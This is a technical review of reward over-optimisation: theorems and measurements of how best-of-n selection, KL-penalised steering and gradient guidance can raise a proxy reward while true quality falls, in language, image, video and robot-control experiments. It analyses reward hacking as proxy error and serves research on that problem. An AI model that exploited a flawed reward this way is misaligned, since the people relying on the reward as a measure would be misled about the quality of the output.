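*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". It covers any method with a single strength setting θ that meets two conditions. First, for any two settings, the ratio of the stronger setting's density to the weaker one's must increase with the proxy percentile u, so that raising θ shifts probability towards higher percentiles. Second, the derivative of the log-density with respect to θ must also increase with u. Best-of-n, where θ is n, meets both conditions. The ratio of its densities for n₂ and n₁ candidates, with n₂ > n₁, is proportional to u raised to the power n₂ − n₁, and the derivative is 1/n + log u, so both increase with u.

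The theorem shows that expected true quality either moves in one direction as θ increases or changes direction exactly once. This leaves four patterns: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline (reward hacking), decline followed by improvement (which the paper calls reward grokking), and steady decline. A corollary determines the pattern from the slope of true quality at the two ends of the proxy ranking. Reward hacking occurs when true quality rises with proxy rank at the bottom of the ranking and falls with it at the top.

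Steady improvement is one of the four possible outcomes, so reward hacking is inevitable only if true quality falls as the proxy score rises through the very top of the ranking. In that case, a large enough n will lower true quality.

The claim of a single turning point is too broad. The theorem allows any bounded true reward, and a small change to the exploit example gives a counterexample. The change adds a fourth kind of output with a probability of one in 10 million, a proxy reward of 5 and a true quality of 10. Expected true quality then rises to 0.96 near n = 50, falls to −4.85 at n = 100,000 and climbs again to 4.48 at n = 10 million. The result of Gui and colleagues guarantees that V has a single peak if Q does. The number of peaks matters in practice because tuning methods such as HedgeTune, which Khalaf and colleagues propose in the same paper as the theorem, search for one best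 setting.

### Competition between right and wrong answers

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses tasks with a checkable answer, where best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With few candidates, the outcome depends on the average scores of the correct and wrong responses, but with many it depends on the upper tails of their score distributions.

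Suppose that the scores of correct responses are normally distributed with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong responses with μ_w and σ_w. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 log m). The spread σ multiplies a term that keeps growing, while the mean μ stays fixed, so the group with the larger spread eventually wins. Best-of-n therefore improves at first and then declines if

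μ_c > μ_w and σ_w > σ_c.

The reward model favours correct responses on average, but its scores for wrong ones vary more. The two maxima are about equal when the number of candidates reaches

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If correct responses score one point higher on average and the standard deviation of wrong responses' scores is larger by 0.5, the turning point n* is about 7. If the standard deviation is larger by only 0.25, n* is about 3,000. The formula is a rough guide because its approximation is poor for small n and leaves out how common correct responses are.

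Yano and colleagues distinguish four phases, which correspond to the four patterns of Khalaf and colleagues. Going from one candidate to two improves accuracy if the reward model scores a random correct response above a random wrong one more than half the time. Accuracy at large n depends instead on the tails of the score distributions. A reward model can therefore pass a test of pairwise accuracy even though best-of-n accuracy tends to zero as n grows. Even in the favourable phases, accuracy improves more slowly than the chance of sampling at least one correct answer. If each response is correct with probability p, the chance that all n are wrong shrinks exponentially, roughly as exp(−np). With Gaussian scores, the failure rate of best-of-n shrinks only about as fast as an inverse power of n.

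### How often real reward models fail this way

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Correct responses had higher average scores across settings, but the scores of wrong responses often had larger variance, and this combination leads to a decline in accuracy as n grows. Accuracy rose and then fell on some sets of problems, most often with the reward model RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, and levelled off or kept improving on others.

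Gui and colleagues found that failures were rare. They tested 65 combinations of 13 learned reward models and five kinds of task, with 32 responses per prompt. In six combinations, all in code generation, responses ranked in the top eighth were correct less often than the average response. One of these reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by n = 32. Three others made results worse from n = 2 onwards, losing between 7.6 and 17.1 points by n = 32.

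The two sets of results are compatible, because a pool of 32 responses is too small to show a turning point at several hundred. The smaller study still shows that, with current reward models, picking the best of a modest number of samples usually doesn't lower true quality on tasks with checkable answers. It also weakens the case against using average accuracy as a guide to steering, because ordinary ranking accuracy identified where a smaller n would help almost as well as a measure confined to the top of the ranking (AUROC 0.972 against 0.983).

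The answers a reward model ranks highest can easily change with its input. In one experiment, Tulu-3 8B scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When it received the problem and the answer together, accuracy peaked at n = 64 and showed no clear decline after that. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6 percentage points. The decline largely disappeared when the researchers replaced the problem with a placeholder, so the missing problem text was not the whole cause. They suspect the changed chat format contributed.

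### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty, which penalises the generator for making rare outputs common, can completely fail to protect against rare exploits when the error in the learned reward is heavy-tailed. They define a quantity as heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t.

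Under that condition, a steered distribution can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. One can construct it by choosing a high threshold t and raising the probability of outputs with rewards above t to c/t. These outputs add at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times a logarithm that grows more slowly than t, so it approaches zero as t increases.

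For example, suppose that the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so one output in a billion scores above 1,000. Raising the share of such outputs to one in 1,000 adds 1.5 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats from the original distribution. Raising the share of outputs that score above 1 million to one in a million also adds 1.5, with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. If the extreme scores come from error, true quality stays the same, since nearly all outputs are unchanged and the few new ones are no better than average. Kwa et al. call this catastrophic Goodhart.

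The theorem shows that such distributions exist, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence would more likely both grow during training. They also prove a result closer to best-of-n, in which only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold are kept. If the error is independent of true quality and has a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average true quality back to that of the base model. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, average true quality rises without limit, provided quality has no upper bound.

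They then tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model for chat responses, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a chat model. The evidence from random strings of tokens was ambiguous. A search for adversarial inputs found texts that scored about two points higher than usual, but the chat model would almost never write them. Producing the best of these texts 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results suggest light tails, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and the tail of the reward is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error.

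True quality can fail to improve even when the error has light tails, because the favourable theorems also require the error to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality and is large only for outputs near the middle of the quality range. Selecting for ever higher scores then favours mediocre outputs with large errors, and true quality ends up no better than average. Bounding the reward does not prevent a decline either. In the exploit example, where the error is largest for the worst outputs, true quality falls even though the proxy never exceeds 4.

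### The scaling laws of Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues made the measurements from which most of this work starts. The generator was a language model with 1.2 billion parameters that answered general instructions, and the gold reward supplied both the training labels for the proxies and the final verdict. They set the average gold reward of the unsteered generator to zero and plotted the gold reward against d = √KL. For best-of-n, the curves followed

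R(d) = d(α − βd).

The coefficient α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β determines how quickly further gains shrink. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 candidates. The gain disappears completely only at d = 4, which would take about 24 million candidates. The rise and fall are symmetrical in d, but the fall is extremely gradual as the number of candidates increases.

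The researchers chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it with up to 60,000, so the larger experiment was a genuine prediction. The formula cannot hold at every distance if quality has a lower limit, because it falls without end. For reinforcement learning, a different curve fitted better:

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation and over-optimisation. A KL divergence that is safe for one method therefore can't be used to judge what is safe for another. The two methods were much more similar when the researchers plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

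Larger proxy reward models were more robust to over-optimisation. As their parameter count rose, the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the count, and β fell. With fewer than about 2,000 preference comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. Above that threshold, more data raised gold rewards and reduced over-optimisation, though the researchers found no clean formula for the effect. The size of the generator made less difference. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

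Independent Gaussian noise cannot explain these curves, because it never makes true quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the initial shortfall to such noise and most of the later decline to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar view. Because the reward models they tested appeared light-tailed, they think the decline comes from a dependence between error and quality, where the features that earn an undeserved high score also tend to make the output worse. They say that Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavier tails than the public ones they tested.

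### The 2026 revision

Gao and colleagues left open how the amount of preference data limits the gain. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues proposed a law for it. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

They derive the upper bound from a model in which each possible response has an independent Gaussian true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. A generator that stays within K nats of the base model can raise its average reward by at most σ√(2K), even if every reward is known exactly. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the best of that many Gaussian draws lies at most about σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean. The upper bound is the smaller of these two limits.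 It also holds for noisy labels, and the researchers construct datasets and reward models that come within a constant factor of it.

The law predicts steeply diminishing returns from data. Multiplying the comparisons by 500, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only 40%. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. The law also implies that the KL budget should grow in line with log(pM), because some of the available gain is missed if the budget is too small, and errors in the proxy are optimised if it is too large. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

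To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used their 70-billion-parameter gold reward to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that any n achieved. For the smallest proxy, trained on noise-free labels, the √log M curve explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve proportional to √M and 57.1% for a straight line. Reweighting the same responses by exp(λ × reward), instead of picking the best one, gave almost the same fits.

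The evidence for very slow growth is strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. Plain log M fitted the smallest proxy's peaks almost as well (99.0%), and slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The square root was clearly better only for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. The researchers increased the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Part of the measured benefit may therefore come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

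The revised law describes the height of the peak but not the decline after it. Once K exceeds log M, the formula gives a plateau, whereas Gao and colleagues' curve turns down. A developer can use the law to estimate how much steering a given dataset supports, but not how much true quality would fall beyond that amount.

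## What larger candidate pools did in image, video and robot experiments

Researchers have to measure whether a larger n lowers true quality for a given generator and reward, because they cannot work it out from theory. Three results can look like over-optimisation. In a plateau, extra candidates stop helping. In a trade-off, the chosen outputs improve in one respect and get worse in another. In a true reversal, overall quality falls as n grows. Image and video experiments mostly show gains, with some plateaus and trade-offs, while the clearest reversals come from robot experiments.

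### Searching for better starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, choosing among images amounts to choosing among starting noises. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, therefore treat best-of-n as a search for good starting noise. They first used SiT-XL, which generates images of a requested ImageNet class (ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs). An image classifier built on CLIP or on DINO, another pretrained image network, scored pools of up to 256 candidates, and they kept the image with the highest score for the requested class.

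They then evaluated sets of 50,000 chosen images. The Inception Score, which rewards images that a separate classifier recognises with confidence, kept improving as the pool grew. FID, which compares the statistics of the whole set with those of real photographs, began to worsen past a certain pool size. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, rose throughout, but recall, the share of the real images' variety that the set covers, fell. Ma and colleagues call this improvement in individual images at the expense of variety "verifier hacking".

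A classifier scores one image at a time, so this reward does not favour variety. Even a flawless classifier would tend to pick the most typical examples of each class. When the researchers chose images that brought the whole set closer to the statistics of real images, FID improved with more search. Since FID was then both the target and the measure, this shows only that a larger pool does not have to reduce variety.

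The researchers also tried local searches, such as repeatedly making small changes to one starting noise and keeping the best version. These preserved more variety on ImageNet, although FID worsened again when the steps were larger. With text prompts and the same amount of computation, the local searches raised the proxy reward less than best-of-n did and an AI judge rated their images lower, so weaker optimisation did not protect quality at this scale.

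A larger pool can also help filter images that gradient guidance has already pushed toward a high score. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) steered an ImageNet generator with one classifier's gradient and checked the results with a separate classifier. Going from two candidates to eight raised accuracy from 25.6% to 35.8% when the steering classifier also picked the winner, and from 29.7% to 49.2% when a different classifier picked it.

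### Text-to-image results with up to 500 candidates

Ma and colleagues next applied best-of-96 to FLUX.1-dev on DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts. An AI judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rated the images out of 100. The average score was 84.3 without selection, 86.0 when an aesthetic predictor chose the image, 86.2 with CLIPScore (which measures how well an image matches its prompt) and 87.1 with ImageReward. Choosing the image with the best average rank across all three gave 88.2.

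In a separate test with this combined ranking, the rating rose from 85.2 after 4 search iterations to 86.4 after 16 and 88.1 after 64, the largest budget tested. The largest gains were in originality (7.8 points) and emotional resonance (5.4), the two qualities that are hardest to check. Accuracy to the prompt rose by 4.5 points and visual quality by 0.6, while internal consistency did not change.

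Choosing candidates by one measure also caused small losses on others. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, and choosing by it lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.69. Choosing by CLIPScore lowered the aesthetic score from 5.79 to 5.68. The judge's overall rating rose in both cases, so these were trade-offs rather than reversals.

Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, measured how such trade-offs change with n. Their generator, Infinity-2B, builds an image in 13 stages, from coarse to fine, rather than by removing noise. With up to 500 candidates per prompt, the highest score grew roughly with the logarithm of the pool size for all three scorers. Choosing by the aesthetic score raised that score from 6.06 to 6.92 with 54 candidates and to 7.19 with 390. CLIPScore fell from 0.71 to 0.68 with 54 candidates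 and to 0.67 with 390, so most of the loss had appeared by n = 54.

The same researchers compared scorers by using each one to pick the best of 195 images per prompt, for 1,800 prompts from T2I-CompBench++, which tests whether an image matches a detailed description. Higher is better in every column.

| Scorer | Colour | Shape | Texture | Position | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one image) | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
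| Aesthetic predictor | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| CLIPScore | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Average of the three rankings | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

Using the aesthetic predictor to choose among 195 times as many images did not improve results on any of these tests. ImageReward did best on colour, shape and texture, but the benchmark scores those with a version of BLIP, the network on which ImageReward is built, so shared errors may account for part of its lead. ImageReward hardly helped with position, which the benchmark scores with a separate object detector. That is consistent with ImageReward's near-chance accuracy on captions that differ only in an object's position. LLaVA-OneVision, a general vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, was much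 better at choosing images with the right layout. ImageReward's weakness on position may depend on the generator, however, since Ma and colleagues raised the position score of FLUX.1-dev from 0.24 to 0.32 by using ImageReward to choose among 64 images.

GenEval, the object-detector test, provides the strongest independent evidence of a gain. Riise and colleagues used beam search, which extends several partial images at once and drops the lowest-scoring ones at each stage. The overall GenEval score rose from 0.67 to 0.83, the counting score from 0.60 to 0.85, and the position score from 0.25 to 0.51.

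### Flash-BoN and the ImageReward plateau

In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) measured the search budget in seconds. Their method skips part of the computation to produce drafts quickly, scores them and finishes only the best at full quality, so it can consider more candidates in the same time. They generated images in batches of eight for up to 300 seconds per prompt.

When ImageReward was used to select images from Wan 2.1, a generator with 1.3 billion parameters, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.331 to about 1.22 within the first batch, then stayed flat for the rest of the 300 seconds. Images selected with two other scorers, HPSv3 and VQAScore, levelled off at ImageReward scores of about 0.65 and 0.59. In the published examples, the images selected with ImageReward converge on one narrow style whatever the prompt. For "a plate without a banana but with two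 apples", the image selected with ImageReward contained a banana, yet had a higher ImageReward score than the images selected with the other scorers.

Rawal and colleagues suspect over-optimisation. The examples do point to a biased reward, but the flat curve shows only that the proxy score stopped rising, not what happened to true quality. If the top score stops rising, later candidates add little optimisation pressure, so most of the harm from the bias should already be present after the first batch. They also describe the jump as a 270% improvement, but that percentage depends on the reward's arbitrary zero point. Adding 1 to every ImageReward score would change it to 67%. Riise and colleagues found that the top ImageReward score kept growing up to 500 candidates, so the plateau is not a general property of ImageReward.

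Tied scores can also cause a plateau. When the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored images from 0 to 10 in whole numbers, more than 80% of prompts had a tie for first place, and about 30% had at least 20 candidates in that tie. Choosing among tied candidates is random, and a larger pool only adds more of them. Rawal and colleagues therefore compared the leading candidates in pairs, which improved the choice, especially in large pools. Using general vision-language models as scorers raised every evaluation metric by 6% to 14%. Given the same amount of time, a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen did worse than the 7-billion one because it was too slow to examine as many candidates.

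### Video results

Video experiments also showed gains, though from smaller pools. In *FIRM-Video* (2026), a reward model chose among up to 16 clips from the generator LaVie. The chosen clips' average score on VBench, a separate set of automatic tests, rose from 80.36 to 80.97 as the pool grew, compared with 79.42 for a random clip. In the paper's more detailed comparison, the score for showing several requested objects rose from 37.7 to 59.0, while the score for colour fell from 89.7 to 88.2. *Video-T1* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found consistent improvement with more starting noises across several video generators.

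In one of these experiments, on driving videos, human raters often preferred best-of-n videos from the 4-billion-parameter model COSMOS-4B to those of a larger model (*Can Test-Time Scaling Improve World Foundation Model?*, 2025). This is evidence of a real gain over a single sample, but it doesn't show how quality changes as n keeps growing.

Choosing clips by one measure of audio-video synchronisation can make them worse on another. *Beyond Time Shifts* (2026) generated several candidates with LTX-2, a model that produces video and audio together. Choosing by DeSync, a measure of timing error, cut that error from 1.08 to 0.16. But the chosen clips scored worse than random ones on AV-Align, another measure of how well sound and picture match (0.054 against 0.070). Both scores are meant to capture synchronisation, so at least one of them must be a poor guide to it.

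Apart from FID on ImageNet, no overall measure of quality got worse as the pool grew in these image and video experiments. This is good evidence that best-of-n usually helps with tens or a few hundred candidates, though the example images from the TIA2 experiment, in which BLIP-2's choices got worse, are weak evidence against this. The experiments provide little evidence about much larger pools, where rarer flaws in the reward would start to matter. Nearly all of the judges were also automatic.

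### A robot with an imperfect simulator

For a robot, researchers can check directly whether an action succeeded. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested best-of-n with π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. A physics simulator predicts the result of each candidate action, and the proxy reward scores that prediction with a fixed formula rather than a learned preference. The researchers could therefore add known errors to the simulator and compare the results with those of an error-free version.

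At each decision, the model proposes n short sequences of movements, with n between 1 and 75. The simulator runs each one forward for five control steps and computes

reward = 0.5 × safety + 0.5 × progress.

Safety is 0 if the simulator predicts no safety violations, such as touching an obstacle or a person's hand, and falls towards −1 as predicted violations add up. Progress ranges from −1 to 1 and rises when the arm approaches, grasps or moves the right object. The robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence, then decides again, for up to 200 control steps. The gold reward is the same formula computed in the unaltered simulator.

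Khattar and colleagues tested three errors: random shifts in the predicted positions of objects (with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres), a simulated arm that responds too weakly to commands, and one that responds too strongly. They ran each of 60 cases from the LIBERO-Safety benchmark ten times. Safe completion means finishing the task without a violation.

| Setting | n | Safe completion | Runs with a violation |
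|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 cases, perfect scorer | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60 cases, imperfect scorers | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Human safety, level 2 (arm too strong) | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Obstacle avoidance, level 0 (arm too strong) | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Handing over a soda can (position errors) | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
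| Placing a banana (arm too weak) | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |
| Placing a frying pan (position errors) | 5 → 75 | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Over all 60 cases, the larger pool still helped. With the imperfect scorers, safe completion rose about half as much as with the perfect scorer, but violations fell only a fifth as much. Even the rise in safe completion is uncertain, because it was 3.2 points and the 600 runs at n = 1 give a 90% interval of about three points either way. Position errors did the most damage. With them, safe completion at n = 75 was 44.5%, and the chosen actions averaged a proxy reward of 0.190 but a gold reward of 0.020.

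The evidence for reversals is weaker than it looks in the table, because Khattar and colleagues picked these groups and tasks after seeing the results. Each group percentage comes from 50 runs and each single-task percentage from only 10, so the drop on the soda can is from five successes to one. With 18 runs per case, the decline on the human safety tasks persisted. Safe completion fell from 77% to 64%, while it stayed above 80% with the perfect scorer. The decline on obstacle avoidance became less clear.

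In both of those groups, the proxy reward also fell between n = 30 and n = 75, so they do not fit the usual pattern, in which the proxy reward rises while quality falls. Obstacle avoidance with position errors fits it better. Over the same range, the proxy reward rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while the gold reward fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217 and safe completion fell from 32% to 20%. On the frying pan task, the proxy reward rose from 0.119 to 0.196 while the gold reward stayed near zero. Quality had little room to fall on this task because the robot almost never completed it with the imperfect scorer. With a perfect scorer, the robot completed it 100% of the time.

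### Why undetected unsafe actions become more common

An unsafe action can get the highest score even when the scorer predicts the violation, if the predicted progress outweighs the penalty. Changing the weights can prevent this, but it doesn't help when the scorer predicts no violation, so Khattar and colleagues counted undetected violations separately, using 40 of the 60 cases.

For position errors, they reused decisions saved from runs at n = 75. They discarded every candidate with a predicted violation and chose the one with the most predicted progress among the first n. Unsafe choices rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. In separate runs with the other two errors, undetected unsafe choices rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong.

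The chance of choosing an unsafe action grows with n because unsafe actions can make faster progress, for example by moving straight past a person's hand instead of around it. Normally the safety penalty offsets that advantage, but an undetected violation carries no penalty. If progress were unrelated to safety, the chance would be the same at every n, because a larger pool contains more safe actions as well as more undetected unsafe ones. Suppose that 2% of the apparently safe candidates are unsafe and that these always show the most progress. One of them would be chosen 10% of the time at n = 5 and 78% of the time at n = 75. The increase in the experiment was much smaller, so the link between danger and progress must be weaker than this example assumes.

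Part of the rise from 95 to 161 may have occurred simply because more difficult decisions were counted at n = 75. At n = 5, the researchers left out 268 decisions at which no candidate looked safe. At n = 75, there were no such decisions. This can't explain the increases for the other two errors, where the number of decisions hardly changed with n.

### Soft selection and reweighting

Khattar and colleagues tried two remedies at n = 75. One, soft selection, chooses candidate i with probability proportional to exp(βRᵢ/σ), where Rᵢ is the candidate's proxy reward and σ is the typical spread of rewards within a pool. At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n, which always takes the candidate with the highest proxy reward.

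| Simulator error | β | Safe completion, best-of-n → soft | Runs with a violation, best-of-n → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Position errors | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

These are favourable settings out of the four that the researchers tested on the same cases, and no single β was best for every error. At β = 0.5 most of the benefit of steering disappeared for the two errors in the arm's response. Two of the soft results are higher than the 49.8% that best-of-n reached with a perfect scorer. This may be chance, or it may mean that always picking the highest-scoring candidate is a poor rule even when the score is exact, since the score covers only the next five control steps.

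The second remedy keeps the same two scores but changes their weights. For each simulator error, the researchers fitted the weights that gave the highest expected gold reward on saved decisions. On the human safety tasks with an arm that was too strong, safe completion then rose from 80% at n = 30 to 86% at n = 75 instead of declining.

The benefit did not carry over to the whole benchmark. With the fitted weights, safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9% when the arm was too strong, and fell from 54.2% to 48.8% when it was too weak, compared with soft selection using the original weights. The weights for those two errors were fitted to just three cases. With position errors, the fitted safety weight was zero, presumably because the predicted violations were too unreliable to use. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%. Fitting the weights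 requires gold rewards, which a robot outside a simulator would not have.

### Robots steered by learned preferences

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, found larger reversals with rewards learned from human comparisons. At each step, their planner simulated 256 variations on a plan from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. It then averaged them, giving more weight to those with higher predicted reward. As the weighting favours high-reward plans more strongly, the method approaches best-of-256. The planner used the true physics, so errors in predicting movement could not have caused the failures.

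One task was to open a drawer. One researcher compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing their true scores, and agreed with the true ranking in 97.6% of the pairs they could decide. With a reward model trained on these choices, the gentlest search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but a search with much sharper weighting failed in all 20. The imitating policy had opened it in all 10 runs without any search. Accurate labels did not prevent the failure because the search reached plans unlike those in the labelled clips.

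More comparisons helped on some tasks. On the drawer task, harder search lowered the true score from 707 to 504 with 500 synthetic comparisons, but raised it from 899 to 948 with 2,000. On a plate-sliding task, harder search lowered the score from 977 to 319 even with 2,000 comparisons. Harder search can also lower the true score for reasons other than errors in the learned reward. On a simulated hopping robot, it lowered the score from 575 to 396 even when the planner used the true reward, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead, too few to predict that the robot would topple over.

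Bakshi and Bose also tested ordinary best-of-n, with a scorer trained on 500 synthetic comparisons. Best-of-n did worse than a single noisy action when n was 16 or more.

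## What stronger gradient guidance does to a sample

Best-of-n can only return an image that the base model produced without guidance. Gradient guidance changes the image during generation, so it can reach rewards that no practical number of random draws would reach. Raising its strength can spoil the output even when the reward is perfect, because the usual ways of computing the guidance make it too strong. When the reward is imperfect, the gradient also leads toward images that the reward model scores incorrectly.

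### One guided step

A guided step starts from a half-finished image x, from which the generator's network predicts the finished image. Most generators work on a compressed version of the image, so a decoder turns the prediction into pixels. The reward model then scores the predicted image. Backpropagation through the reward model, the decoder and the generator gives the gradient of the reward with respect to x. The sampler multiplies this gradient by λ, adds it to its usual direction and takes the step. The next step starts from the altered image.

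The backpropagation in gradient guidance takes a lot of time and memory. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, timed Universal Guidance, a standard version of the method, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Generating four images took 58 seconds instead of 7, and memory use roughly tripled.

### The exact correction and its estimate

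Scoring one predicted image is a shortcut for the exact correction, the gradient of log hₜ(x), where hₜ(x) averages exp(λr) over all the finished images that could still follow from x. With time running from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished image), the exactly guided flow is

dx/dt = bₜ(x) + ((1 − t)/t) ∇log hₜ(x).

If the sampler estimates hₜ from k look-ahead samples, the i-th of which is X₁⁽ⁱ⁾, the gradient becomes

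Σᵢ wᵢ λ∇r(X₁⁽ⁱ⁾), with wᵢ proportional to exp(λr(X₁⁽ⁱ⁾)),

so guesses with higher rewards count for more. With k = 1, the only weight is 1 and the estimate is simply λ times the gradient of one guess's reward. It contains no information about the other images to which x might lead.

Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the random errors in these estimates cancel out as the sampler takes more and smaller steps. A systematic error remains for every finite k, however many denoising steps the sampler takes.

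### Overshooting with a perfect reward

They calculated this error for a Gaussian base distribution and a reward r(x) = −(x − a)², which is highest at a. One dimension is enough to show the effect. Suppose that the finished images still reachable from x have mean m and variance s². Up to a constant, the exact correction is the gradient of

−λ(m − a)² / (1 + 2λs²),

while a single look-ahead sample gives, on average, the gradient of −λ(m − a)². The push is therefore too strong by a factor of 1 + 2λs². Scoring the network's average prediction, as in the usual guided step, gives the same push here, because that prediction is m.

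The exact correction is weaker because hₜ depends mostly on the best images that x can still lead to. Early in generation, much is undecided and even a poor x can still lead to good images, so moving x improves the chance of a good image less than a single guess at the final image suggests.

These excessive pushes accumulate. Let q be λ times the variance of the base distribution. Exact tilting moves the mean a fraction 2q/(1 + 2q) of the way to the reward's peak and leaves 1/(1 + 2q) of the variance. With one look-ahead sample, the mean moves by a fraction

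√(πq) exp(−q) erfi(√q), where erfi(z) = (2/√π) ∫₀ᶻ exp(u²) du,

and the remaining variance is exp(−2q).

| q = λ × variance | Mean moved, exact | Mean moved, one sample | Variance left, exact | Variance left, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 19% | 83% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 72% | 50% | 37% |
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 33% | 14% |
| 2 | 80% | 128% | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 91% | 116% | 9% | less than 0.01% |

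The shortcut is nearly harmless at q = 0.1, but at q = 1 it moves the mean past the peak and leaves less than half the variance it should.

All of this is sampler error, and it can lower true quality even when the reward measures that quality perfectly. Suppose the base distribution has variance 1 and its mean lies four units from the peak. Doubling λ from 1 to 2 raises the average reward from −2.11 to −0.84 under exact tilting, but lowers it from −0.23 to −1.27 with one look-ahead sample.

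At λ = 1 in this example, the shortcut gets a higher reward than exact tilting by losing most of the base model's variety, which the reward does not measure. A sampler that reaches higher rewards is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

Lowering λ only partly corrects the problem. If the target is the tilted distribution at q = 1, guidance at q = 0.44 gives the correct mean but leaves 41% of the variance instead of 33%, a small error. For a target of q = 5, matching the mean in the same way leaves 24% instead of 9%. Developers do not know how far to lower λ, because they cannot calculate the tilted distribution of a real generator.

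Many practical samplers also add less noise early on than the theory requires. This has the opposite effect, moving the mean too little and leaving the outputs too spread out. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that this partly offsets the overshoot, but no practical noise schedule of this kind recovers the correct distribution.

### More look-ahead samples or a damped reward

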